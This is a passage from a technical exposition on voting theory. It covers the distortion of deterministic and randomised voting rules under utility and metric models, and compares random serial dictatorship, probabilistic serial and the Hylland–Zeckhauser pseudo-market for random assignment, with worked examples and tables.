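The advantage of lotteries is thus fairly robust to the choice of convention, but the m² figure is specific to unit-sum. Changing the goal matters more than changing the convention. Ebadian, Kahng, Peters and Shah prove that the best lottery has a distortion of order log m when the goal is to maximise the geometric mean of everyone's utilities, or equivalently their product. This result needs no normalisation because it does not depend on the unit each person uses.

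### The best lottery for a given set of ballots

Worst-case bounds describe the least favourable profile, and most profiles allow a lower distortion. A group that has already voted would rather know the best lottery for its own ballots. Boutilier and colleagues showed how to calculate this lottery with a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that can be solved quickly. The number of variables in their program is proportional to nm², but a later theorem leads to a much smaller program.

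*Computational Aspects of Distortion*, by Ebadian and colleagues, proves that the search for worst cases can be limited to dichotomous utilities, for any lottery on any preference profile. With dichotomous utilities, each voter divides her utility equally among her top r alternatives, and r can differ from voter to voter. Any other utilities are a weighted average of these. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) combines (1, 0, 0) with weight 0.2, (1/2, 1/2, 0) with weight 0.2 and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with weight 0.6.

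To test whether a lottery's distortion is at most d, take each alternative a in turn and ask whether its welfare could exceed d times the lottery's. Voters contribute to this comparison separately. If a voter values her top r alternatives equally, and the lottery elects one of them with probability P, she contributes

- (1 − d·P)/r if a is among her top r, and
- −d·P/r if it is not.

The distortion is at most d exactly when, for every a, the voters' contributions sum to zero or less, with r chosen separately for each voter to make her contribution as large as possible. This leaves only m cases to check for each voter, instead of a continuum of possible utilities.

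The best lottery is the one that passes this test with the smallest d. Because d multiplies the probabilities, the constraints are not linear in the unknowns, so Ebadian and colleagues treat each product of d and a probability as a single unknown. The probabilities sum to 1, so the new unknowns sum to d, and the task becomes to minimise their sum subject to linear constraints. Dividing each unknown by the sum recovers the lottery. Further changes to the formulation reduce the numbers of variables and constraints to a multiple of nm. With 1,000 voters and 50 alternatives, nm is 50,000, while nm² is 2.5 million.

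A three-voter profile from *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* shows what the program does:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, a, c |
| 3 | a, c, b |

The solution has unknowns of 10/11 for a, 7/11 for b and 0 for c. They sum to 17/11, so the lowest possible distortion is about 1.55, and the lottery that achieves it elects a with probability 10/17 and b with probability 7/17. Two worst cases both give this distortion. In one, voter 2 cares only about b and the others are indifferent between all the alternatives. In the other, voters 1 and 3 care only about a and voter 2 is indifferent. More probability for a would increase the distortion in the first case, and more for b would increase it in the second. Random dictatorship elects a with probability 2/3 and has a distortion of 1.67 on this profile, while electing a outright has a distortion of 2.5.

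The new, smaller program makes the method usable on real ballots. Ebadian and colleagues ran both programs on 7,742 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The median running time fell from about 52 seconds with the older program to less than one second with the new one. On most simulated profiles with 1,000 voters and 60 alternatives, the older program had not finished after three hours, while the new one took less than two and a half minutes.

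### Exact figures for two to five alternatives

In an election with four candidates, the constants hidden in results such as "order √m" can matter more than the growth rate. At m = 5, for instance, the general bounds show only that the best lottery's distortion is between 1.1 and 4.5. Ebadian and colleagues calculated much sharper figures, mainly for randomised scoring rules. These rules award points by ballot position and elect each alternative with probability proportional to its total points. An equivalent procedure is to draw a voter at random and then elect the alternative at a randomly drawn position on her ballot, with fixed odds for each position. Random dictatorship is the special case that always draws the top position.

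These rules appeal partly because people can understand them. In *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023) argue that rules with intricate randomisation may be too complex to explain to the people affected. A stable lottery seems to be an example, since it requires an algorithm for solving a game between committees and challengers.

Finding a scoring rule's exact distortion requires a search over electorates of every size. Dichotomous utilities make this manageable, as does the fact that, in the worst case, a voter who is indifferent between two alternatives always ranks the one with lower welfare first. A voter's type therefore depends only on which alternatives she values. With five alternatives there are at most 30 types, and the search chooses what fraction of the electorate belongs to each.

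| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any lottery | 1.5 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Best randomised scoring rule | 1.5 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Harmonic scores alone | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| "Golden Rule" | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Plurality (deterministic) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 13.5 |

The lower bounds come from a computer search for profiles on which even the best lottery does badly. With five alternatives, the best scoring rule is within 8 per cent of the bound, so there is little reason to use a more complicated rule when there are few alternatives. That rule picks the chosen ballot's first choice about 66 per cent of the time, the second 21 per cent, the third 9 per cent and the fourth 4 per cent, and never the last. Random dictatorship is nearly as good with two alternatives but quickly gets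 worse by comparison as the number grows. At four and five alternatives its distortion is exactly m − 1, the same ratio as in the example where everyone shares a second choice.

The plurality row uses the formula 1 + m²/2. Ebadian and colleagues report 3, 5.5, 8.333 and 11.418 for the best deterministic scoring rules they found for two to five alternatives. The first two figures are plurality's, and the last two are too low for the rules listed. Their rule for four alternatives awards 0.65 points for a first place, 0.26 for a second, 0.09 for a third and none for a fourth. If three voters submit the rankings a, b, c, d; c, b, d, a; and d, b, a, c, then b wins with 0.78 points against 0.74 for each of the others. If each voter values only her first choice, b's welfare is zero and the distortion is unbounded. Their calculation assumes that, in the worst case, anyone who prefers the winner to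 the best alternative ranks the winner first and values everything equally, but a voter who ranks the winner second can value it at zero. The rule listed for five alternatives has the same problem. The randomised figures do not depend on this assumption.

Harmonic scores alone beat the Golden Rule at every size shown in the table, even though the Golden Rule has the best growth rate of any randomised scoring rule, of order √(m log m). The Golden Rule adds the same bonus to the harmonic points for every position. The paper gives this bonus as 1/m, but its figures for two and three alternatives match a bonus of H/m, which makes half of the lottery uniform and gives the original harmonic rule of Boutilier and colleagues.

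The uniform half of the Golden Rule loses a lot of welfare in small elections. If both voters in a two-alternative election care only about a, the rule still elects b with probability 5/12. Its ratio is then 12/7, or 1.714, as in the table. Harmonic scores alone would elect a with probability 2/3, for a ratio of 1.5. With three alternatives, a unanimous favourite is again the Golden Rule's worst case.

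The uniform half guarantees an expected welfare of at least n/(2m), whatever the voters' utilities. Harmonic scores alone guarantee n/(mH), because alternatives that nobody values can collect many of the points for second and lower places. The uniform half therefore adds little to the guarantee with five alternatives, where H is about 2.3, but makes it nearly four times as large with 1,000, where H is about 7.5.

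## Electing one alternative when costs are distances

With 100 alternatives and unit-sum utilities, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of about 5,000. With metric costs, a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of 3, and a lottery can achieve one below 2.13, for any number of alternatives. Most papers on metric costs use the word "candidates" for alternatives.

### What the triangle inequality adds

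Suppose a rule elects candidate w when another candidate, o, has the lowest cost. Let D be the distance between w and o. As explained earlier, no voter can lose more than D when w wins instead of o. A voter who prefers w to o must be at least D/2 away from o, because otherwise o would be closer than w.

Let s be the share of voters who prefer w to o. These voters lose nothing when w wins, and they alone make o's average cost at least sD/2. The remaining voters, a share of 1 − s, lose at most D each. The ratio of w's cost to o's is therefore at most

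1 + (1 − s)D ÷ (sD/2) = 2/s − 1.

*Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (Peters, 2026) extends this bound from single candidates to groups of them. The bound does not depend on the number of candidates. Under unit-sum utilities, w's supporters may be almost indifferent between w and o while everyone else strongly prefers o. With metric costs, this can happen only if w's supporters are far from both candidates, and then o also has a high cost.

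The same ballots can lead to very different distortion under the two frameworks. In the earlier example, nine equal groups have different favourites and everyone ranks b second. Electing b has unbounded distortion under unit-sum utilities, but with metric costs its distortion is at most 1.25, because eight ninths of the voters prefer b to any given favourite.

Not every rule benefits from the triangle inequality. With m candidates, a plurality winner may be ranked first by only 1/m of the voters, and plurality's distortion can reach 2m − 1, or 199 with 100 candidates. This happens if the other m − 1 candidates and all their supporters are at one point, and the winner's supporters are halfway between that point and the winner.

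A Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats every other in a majority vote, has a distortion of at most 3, since s is at least 1/2 against any rival. But such a candidate may not exist. If three voters submit the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, each candidate loses to another by two votes to one. Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl, who introduced metric distortion in 2015, proved that the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise majority votes, always has a distortion of at most 5. They conjectured that some other rule guarantees at most 3.

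### Two voters and two candidates

No deterministic rule can do better than 3, and no lottery can do better than 2. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, explains both limits with one small election. Voter 1 prefers a and voter 2 prefers b. If a and b are one unit apart, these positions are both consistent with the rankings:

| Positions | Total cost of a | Total cost of b |
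|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 at a, voter 2 halfway between a and b | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Voter 1 halfway between a and b, voter 2 at b | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The voter in the middle is indifferent and can rank either candidate first. If a deterministic rule elects a, its cost is three times the minimum in the second row. If it elects b, its cost is three times the minimum in the first row. Choosing the winner with a fair coin has an expected cost of 1 in both rows, twice the minimum. As with unit-sum utilities, biasing the coin makes the worst case worse.

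### Plurality Veto

Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of 3. Two years later, Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe found a much simpler rule, Plurality Veto, with the same guarantee. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns, in any fixed order, removing one point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points. The last candidate with points wins.

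Suppose voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates a, b, c, voter 3 ranks them b, c, a, and voters 4 and 5 rank them c, b, a. The initial scores are 2 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c.

| Voter | Removes a point from | Points left for (a, b, c) | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | (2, 1, 1) | 4 |
| 2 | c | (2, 1, 0) | 5 |
| 3 | a | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | a | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 5 | b | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

Candidate b wins despite having the fewest first places. The last column illustrates the idea behind the proof. Each point comes from a voter's first place, so whenever voter v removes a point, we can pair her with the voter u who supplied it. There are as many points as voters, so each voter supplies one point and removes one. The winner, w, still has points at every turn, so when v chooses to remove a point from u's first choice, she could remove one from w instead. She therefore likes w at least as much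 as u's first choice.

Let t be u's first choice and o the candidate with the lowest cost. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, give the rest of the argument in a few lines. Writing d for distance,

d(v, w) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, t) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o).

The first step uses v's preference for w over t, the second uses the triangle inequality, and the third uses the fact that u likes t at least as much as o. Every voter appears once as v and once as u, so adding these inequalities over all pairs shows that the total cost of w is at most three times that of o.

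One drawback is that the order of the voters can change the winner. In the two-voter election, whoever goes first removes the other voter's favourite and gets her own. Kizilkaya and Kempe later removed this asymmetry with a version in which all voters reduce the scores simultaneously and at the same rate. This version also has a distortion of 3.

*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result that a rule with distortion x for average cost has distortion at most x + 2 for many other measures, including the cost to the worst-off voter. For Plurality Veto, the distortion for these measures is at most 5.

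### Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship has a distortion slightly less than 3, and the proof needs no pairing. If the rule draws voter u and elects her favourite, t, the cost to any other voter v is again at most d(v, o) + 2d(u, o). Voter u's own cost is at most d(u, o). Averaging over all n possible draws gives a distortion of at most 3 − 2/n. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) credits this bound to Anshelevich and Postl.

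This bound is exact. Seddighin and Seddighin describe a star with n arms, each one unit long, with a candidate at the end of each arm and another, z, at the centre. Each voter is halfway along her own arm and ranks the candidate at its end first and z second. The average cost of z is 1/2, while every other candidate has an average cost of 3/2 − 1/n. Any rule that elects only voters' first choices, including Plurality Veto, therefore has a ratio of 3 − 2/n. A lottery can do better in large elections only if it sometimes elects a candidate whom nobody ranks first.

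Maximal lotteries can do this. If a candidate is drawn from a maximal lottery and a voter is drawn from the electorate, the voter prefers any given rival to the drawn candidate with probability at most 1/2, where drawing the rival itself counts as half a win. Germain Kreweras introduced these lotteries in the 1960s. They always exist because they are equilibrium strategies in a game where two players each name a candidate and a random voter picks the winner. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, and in the three-voter cycle each candidate gets 1/3.

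A maximal lottery's distortion is also 3, but it does badly in different cases from random dictatorship. In the star, it elects z, the best choice, with certainty. With two candidates and a 51–49 split, it elects the majority's favourite with certainty, and the ratio can be almost 3, compared with about 2 for random dictatorship.

Moses Charikar, Prasanna Ramakrishnan, Kangning Wang and Hongxun Wu used this contrast in 2024 to bring the distortion below 3 for the first time. They combined a maximal lottery with a variant of random dictatorship, in which a random voter chooses from a restricted set of candidates who do well in pairwise votes. The combination has a distortion of at most 2.753.

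### Half veto, half maximal lottery

*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Frank and Ye, August 2026) independently reduced the bound to 5/2 with a simpler mixture. Half of the time, its rule uses a maximal lottery. Otherwise, it runs the simultaneous veto process and elects each candidate with probability proportional to its average score over the process, instead of the last survivor. In the five-voter election, this veto lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.27, 0.35 and 0.39. The maximal lottery always elects b, so the mixture elects b with probability 0.67.

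The proof relies on a test that Charikar and his colleagues devised. Take any group of candidates that includes o, and define two quantities:

- r is the share of voters who rank some candidate outside the group above o.
- ℓ is the probability that the rule elects an outsider whom a randomly drawn voter ranks below the entire group.

Roughly, ℓ measures how many voters the outcome hurts, and r measures how many must be some distance from o anyway. If ℓ is at most λr for every such group, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ.

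For a maximal lottery, ℓ is at most r and also at most 1/2. For the veto lottery, it is at most r². The veto lottery does well when r is small, because voters who agree about which candidates are bad together veto them early. The maximal lottery is more useful when r is large. The average of the two bounds never exceeds 3r/4, so λ is 3/4 and the distortion is at most 5/2. At r = 1/2, for example, the two bounds are 1/2 and 1/4, and their average of 3/8 is three quarters of r. Ye also proved that changing the weights of the two lotteries cannot improve the guarantee, even if the weights depend on the ballots.

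### A single draw from a stable lottery

The stable lotteries described earlier choose committees. Cai and colleagues use a version that draws k candidates independently from the same lottery. The lottery is stable if, for every rival candidate, a random voter prefers that rival to all k draws with probability at most 1/(k + 1). To elect one candidate, their rule draws once from this lottery. The rule is a maximal lottery when k = 1 and approaches random dictatorship as k grows.

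Both of those extremes have a distortion of 3, but with k = 2 it is only 7/3. A family of elections shows why an intermediate value helps. Suppose the lottery never elects o, and every candidate it can elect is one unit away from o. There are two types of voter:

- Some voters are located at o and rank it first. Each loses 1 when another candidate wins.
- The others are half a unit from o and rank it above only part of the lottery. They lose 1 if the winner is from that part, and nothing otherwise.

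Voters of the first type do the most damage because they add to the loss without adding to o's cost. Stability limits their number.

| Rule | Voters located at o | Part of the lottery that the others rank below o | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery (k = 1) | 1/2 | none | 3 |
| Stable lottery with k = 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 7/3 |
| Random dictatorship | none | nearly all | nearly 3 |

In the middle row, the chance that a random voter prefers o to both draws is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3, the most that stability allows. The average loss is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 and o's average cost is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so the ratio is 1 + 4/3 = 7/3. Increasing k reduces the number of voters at o but lets the others rank o higher. With k = 3 these effects cancel and the worst ratio is again 7/3, while with k = 4 it rises to about 2.38. The last row of the table is the star.

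These calculations cover only one family of elections. To prove that 7/3 is the worst case overall, Cai and colleagues use another property of the stable lottery. If a voter picked at random chooses her favourite from three independent draws from the lottery, her choice has the same distribution as a single draw. This is true on average over the electorate, but not for each voter.

The goal of the proof is to bound each voter's expected loss by a multiple of her distance to o. No such bound works for a voter located at o, because her distance is zero, but her favourite of three draws tends to be much closer to o than a single draw is. Cai and colleagues therefore add a correction to each voter's inequality that compares the values of a function at these two distances. The correction is negative for voters near o, can be positive for others, and averages to zero across the electorate. With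 a suitable function, every voter's corrected inequality holds with λ = 2/3, so the distortion is at most 1 + 4/3.

### From 7/3 to 2.1248

If a voter ranks a rival above a share r of the lottery, the voter prefers the rival to all k independent draws with probability r^k. Shah makes the number of draws random, which replaces r^k with a weighted average of powers of r. Using 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws with suitable probabilities gives a distortion of at most 2.1441. No fixed distribution of the number of draws can get below 2.136.

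Cai and colleagues go further and allow any continuous, increasing function g(r). For each g there is a lottery under which no rival's average value of g(r) across voters exceeds the average of g between 0 and 1. Voters located at o have r = 1, so g(1) must be much larger than the average of g to keep their number small. But if g is close to zero everywhere below 1, nearly everyone can rank o just behind her favourite, as in the star. Cai and colleagues therefore chose a function that rises steadily through the middle ranks and then steeply near 1.

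They found it by working backwards from difficult elections, each of which rules out some shapes of g. Two families of elections can be used to prove that no g achieves less than 2.1232, and the chosen function achieves 2.1248. Further computer-checked proofs place the best possible value for these lotteries between 2.12465 and 2.12466, so a noticeably lower value would need a different kind of rule.

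There is little room left for improvement. Researchers once conjectured that some lottery achieves 2, the limit from the two-voter election. Two papers disproved this, and the stronger result, by Charikar and Ramakrishnan in 2022, shows that no lottery can guarantee less than 2.1126. Cai and colleagues would be surprised if a natural rule matched this bound exactly, because the election behind it is so artificial.

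### Lotteries over two candidates

All these bounds concern expected cost, and a lottery over many candidates may occasionally elect one that most voters find unacceptable. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved that any candidate a maximal lottery can elect has a distortion below 8.124, which limits this risk. They also proved that a rule can achieve a distortion below 3 by drawing the winner with equal probabilities from a list of constant length, and they conjectured that two names are enough. Publishing a short list and drawing from it would be easy to explain and check.

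Seddighin and Seddighin proved a version of this conjecture in November 2026. They showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, every election has a lottery over two candidates, with possibly unequal probabilities, whose distortion is at most 3 − ε. Their ε is extremely small. Starting from 1/ε, we would have to apply the logarithm at least 4,005 times to get down to 1. The case of equal probabilities remains open.

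The improvement is much larger when one candidate is popular. Suppose half of the voters rank b first. A veto process selects a second candidate, a. Everyone vetoes, but only the other half's first choices count towards the initial scores. Let α be the part of o's average cost due to b's supporters, and β the part due to everyone else. The cost of b exceeds o's by at most 2α, and the cost of a exceeds it by at most 4β. Electing b with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3 therefore limits the expected excess to 4/3 of o's cost, so the distortion is at most 7/3. If only a quarter of the voters rank b first, the same method gives a distortion of 2.85, and if only a tenth do, 2.98.

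No rule that randomises over two candidates can guarantee a distortion below 7/3. In some elections, for any two candidates, about two thirds of the voters prefer some third candidate, c, to both. Peters places every voter at distance 1 from c and from the candidates she prefers to c, and at distance 3 from the rest. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Whichever of the two candidates wins, about two thirds of the voters have a cost of 3 and the others have a cost of at least 1, so the average cost is at least about 7/3, compared with 1 for c.

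### When a rule sees only pairwise votes

Many traditional rules, including Copeland, use only the results of pairwise votes rather than full rankings. The table shows how the best possible distortion depends on the information available. It draws on Cai and colleagues and on Lin and Wang's *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026).

| Information available to the rule | Best deterministic rule | Best lottery |
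|---|---|---|
| The winner of each pairwise vote | 5 | 4 |
| The vote shares in each pairwise vote | 3.1828 to 3.8284 | 3 |
| How often each order of any three candidates occurs | 3 to 3.8284 | 7/3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | 2.1126 to 2.1248 |

An election on a line shows why a deterministic rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise contest cannot beat 5. Candidate a is at −2, c is at 0 and b is at 2, with half of the voters at 0 and half at 1. The voters' average distance is 0.5 to c and 2.5 to a, which is five times as far. Everyone prefers c to a, while a ties with b and b ties with c. A few extra voters can turn the ties into narrow wins, so that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. All three candidates look alike in this cycle, so whichever one the rule elects could be the one at −2.

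Vote shares would show that c beats a overwhelmingly, but they do not show each voter's ranking, which Plurality Veto requires. Lin and Wang's rule achieves 3.8284 with vote shares alone. Lin and Wang also constructed an election with 17 candidates in which no deterministic rule using only vote shares can guarantee less than 3.1828.

The first row of the stable-lottery table shows why the limit for lotteries is 3. In that example, half of the voters rank o first, half rank it last, and the other candidates appear in random order. Every pairwise vote is a tie, so a rule that uses only vote shares cannot distinguish o from the others and will almost never elect it when there are many candidates.

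Data on triples would identify o, because o never comes second among three candidates. But in the second row of that table, o comes first, second and third equally often within every triple, so these data can't identify it and the limit is 7/3. The stable lottery with k = 2 reaches this limit, because it depends only on how often each candidate is the favourite within a triple. With data on every group of four candidates, the best lottery achieves exactly 2.2, less than 0.1 above the lower bound for rules that use full rankings.

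## Random assignment and three meanings of efficiency

In an election everyone gets the same outcome, so replacing one winner with another usually helps some voters and hurts others. People can exchange items, however, so another lottery may give everyone better prospects than the one a mechanism chooses. We can identify this kind of loss without comparing one person's gains with another's. Whether we can detect it from the rankings depends on which of three definitions of efficiency we use.

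### Two mechanisms, one set of rankings

*A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) introduced the probabilistic serial mechanism and compared it with random serial dictatorship. In its best-known example, persons 1 and 2 rank four items in the order a, b, c, d, while persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c.

Random serial dictatorship draws an order of the people at random, and each in turn takes their favourite remaining item. Everyone's top two items are a and b, so the first two people to pick always take those, and the last two get c and d. Person 1 receives

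- a if she picks first (probability 1/4) or picks second after person 3 or 4 (1/6), which makes 5/12;
- b if she picks second after person 2, with probability 1/12;
- c if she picks third (1/4) or picks last after person 3 or 4 has picked third (1/6), which again makes 5/12;
- d if she picks last after person 2 has picked third, with probability 1/12.

Probabilistic serial treats each item as one unit of probability. Over one unit of time, everyone acquires shares of their favourite available item at the same speed. Persons 1 and 2 start on a, and persons 3 and 4 start on b. Both items run out at time 1/2. Persons 1 and 2 would like b next, but none is left, so they move on to c. Persons 3 and 4 likewise skip a and move on to d. Items c and d run out at time 1.

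| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship, persons 1 and 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Random serial dictatorship, persons 3 and 4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Probabilistic serial, persons 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probabilistic serial, persons 3 and 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Everyone prefers the probabilistic serial outcome. It moves a probability of 1/12 from each person's second choice to their first, and another 1/12 from their last choice to their third. This raises each person's expected utility for any values that match their ranking and have no ties.

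A lottery must still turn the shares into an actual assignment. Drawing separately for each person could give two people the same item, but here a single coin toss avoids this. If it lands heads, persons 1 to 4 receive a, c, b and d respectively, and if it lands tails, they receive c, a, d and b. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that a lottery over assignments can produce the required probabilities whenever each person's probabilities add up to 1 and each item's probabilities do too.

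### Efficiency after the draw and before it

An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other assignment makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A lottery is ex post efficient if every assignment it can select is Pareto efficient. Random serial dictatorship is always ex post efficient. Whoever picks first gets her favourite item, so any other item would make her worse off. Whoever picks second gets her favourite of the remaining items, and the same reasoning applies down the order.

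Once the draw is over, no exchange can help one person without hurting another. The waste arises because the useful exchanges are between outcomes of different draws. Person 1 sometimes receives b and person 3 sometimes receives a, and both would like to trade. But person 1 gets b only when she and person 2 are the first two to pick, and person 3 gets a only when he and person 4 are, so they never hold these items in the same draw.

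Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, give a striking illustration using the same four people. Compare two coin tosses, each between two assignments:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin, heads | a | b | d | c |
| First coin, tails | c | d | b | a |
| Second coin, heads | a | d | b | c |
| Second coin, tails | c | b | d | a |

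Each person's chances of getting each item are the same under both coins. The first coin always selects a Pareto efficient assignment, which serial dictatorship would produce with the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 3, 4, 1, 2. The second always selects an inefficient one, since persons 2 and 4 would want to swap items after either result. Ex post efficiency therefore depends on how a lottery combines people's chances, even when each person cares only about their own chances.

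Ordinal efficiency is based on each person's probabilities of receiving each item. One lottery stochastically dominates another for a person if, for every k, it gives her at least as high a probability of receiving one of her top k items, and a higher probability for some k. Equivalently, it gives her higher expected utility for every strict utility function consistent with her ranking. A random assignment is ordinally efficient if no other random assignment gives someone a dominating lottery while giving everyone else either the same lottery or a dominating one.

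Every ordinally efficient assignment is ex post efficient. If a lottery might select an assignment in which some people would all gain by trading, we can replace that assignment with the result of the trade and improve the chances of everyone who trades. The converse fails in the four-person example, although Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez note that it holds with three people or fewer.

A person would trade y for x if she prefers x and has some chance of receiving y. An assignment is ordinally inefficient exactly when such trades form a cycle, like the one in which person 1 would trade b for a and person 3 would trade a for b. Probabilistic serial never leaves a cycle. Nobody starts acquiring an item until every item they prefer has run out, so if someone would trade y for x, x must have run out before y. A cycle is therefore impossible, because some item would have to run out before itself.

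Averaging ordinally efficient lotteries can produce one that is not ordinally efficient. For example, each result of the first coin is ordinally efficient as a certain outcome, but the coin toss between them is not. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, prove that ex post and ordinal efficiency coincide for a preference profile exactly when mixing ordinally efficient lotteries always produces another ordinally efficient lottery. Random serial dictatorship mixes the outcomes of all picking orders with equal weight.

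According to *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026), random serial dictatorship is truthful but not ordinally efficient, while the reverse is true of probabilistic serial.

### How often random serial dictatorship falls short

The ordinal inefficiency in the four-person example is typical of large problems. Manea (2009), in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*, proved that with n people and n different items, the share of preference profiles for which random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient approaches zero as n grows.

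The proof depends on whether any items go only to people who rank them first, whatever the picking order. If there are no such items, then for any item x, some order gives x to a person who prefers another item, y. Some order also gives y to a person who prefers something else, and so on. Because there are finitely many items, this chain eventually returns to an item already on it, creating a cycle of trades. Manea then shows that, in most large profiles, every item can go to someone who does not rank it first.

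Random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient when everyone has the same ranking, because nobody then has anything to trade on the basis of rankings alone. But Manea's result still holds when some items are more popular than others, provided the ratio of popularity between the most and least popular items stays bounded as the problem grows.

School places need a different model because a school has many identical seats. Manea fixes the number of schools, gives them equal capacity and makes each school s times as popular as the next. With ten schools, the probability of ordinal efficiency approaches 0 as the number of students grows if s is 8 or less. It approaches 1 if s is above 9, but few cities have schools that differ so much in popularity. He leaves the values in between open.

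These results concern how often an improvement exists, and the improvement may be tiny. In a large problem where the number of copies of each item matches its expected popularity, nearly everyone gets their favourite, but the probability of ordinal efficiency still approaches zero. Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima proved that the two mechanisms give almost the same probabilities when there are many copies of each item, so the inefficiency becomes small. Manea replies that this result covers only problems with far more copies of each item than types of item. That describes many school systems but not university housing, where each room may be different.

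### A loss that rankings cannot reveal

Now suppose three people all rank three items a, b, c. An ordinal mechanism that treats identical reports identically has to give everyone a third of each item, and both random serial dictatorship and probabilistic serial do this. The people differ in how much they like b:

| | Values for (a, b, c) | Expected utility from a third of each | Expected utility if person 3 gets b |
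|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Person 2 | (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Person 3 | (1, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the last column, person 3 receives b for certain, and persons 1 and 2 toss a coin for a and c. All three are better off. Starting from equal thirds, person 3 gives each of the others a 1/6 chance of a and a 1/6 chance of c, and receives a 1/3 chance of b from each. Person 1 loses about 0.07 by giving up the chance of b and gains about 0.17 from the extra chance of a.

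The exchange helps everyone because person 3 prefers b to an even chance of a or c, while the other two have the opposite preference. This conclusion doesn't require comparing values between people, since rescaling anyone's values would not change which outcome that person prefers.

Ex ante efficiency captures this kind of loss. A random assignment is ex ante efficient if no other assignment gives everyone at least as much expected utility and someone more. Ex ante efficiency implies ordinal efficiency, because an assignment that stochastically dominates another also gives higher expected utility. The converse is false, since equal thirds are ordinally efficient but not ex ante efficient. They are ordinally efficient because, with identical rankings, nobody can get a better chance of *a* unless someone else gets a worse one.

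People with evenly spaced values can lose out too. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) discusses four people who each value their choices, from first to last, at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three of them rank the items a, b, c, d and the fourth ranks them b, a, c, d. Probabilistic serial gives the fourth person a 1/2 chance of b, 1/4 of c and 1/4 of d. He would do better to swap his 1/4 chance of c for an extra 1/8 chance each of b and d, because b is worth 3 to him. The other three could make this trade and be as well off as before, because they value b at 2 and d at 0, so an even chance of either is worth the same to them as c.

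*Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025) proves that, with n people, no alternative to probabilistic serial can multiply everyone's expected utility by more than ln n + 1, which is about 5.6 for 100 people. Earlier work had found cases where an alternative achieves a gain of this order. The loss in total welfare can be much larger, because an alternative may help some people a great deal while others lose a little.

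### The Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudo-market

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, devised a cardinal mechanism that achieves ex ante efficiency without real money. Their interest came partly from the assignment of Harvard freshmen to residence halls. Everyone receives the same budget of artificial currency and spends it on probability shares, which must add up to 1. In practice, people only report their utilities. The organiser calculates prices at which total demand for each item equals its supply, and buys each person the best lottery within their budget.

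Suppose each person in the three-person example has a budget of 1, and the prices are 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Each person can afford b for certain, an even chance of a or c, or a mixture of these. The even chance is worth 0.5 to each of them. Person 3 chooses b, which is worth 0.8 to them, while persons 1 and 2 choose the even chance because b is worth only 0.2 to them. Together they demand one unit of each item, so the market clears, and the result is the outcome that all three prefer to equal thirds.

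Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that market-clearing prices always exist, and they showed that the resulting assignment is efficient by comparing total costs. Suppose another assignment made one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must hold a lottery she could not afford, since otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's lottery must cost at least as much as before, because the mechanism buys each person the cheapest of her best options. The new assignment would then cost more in total. But both assignments contain the same items at the same prices, so their total costs must be equal, and no such improvement can exist.

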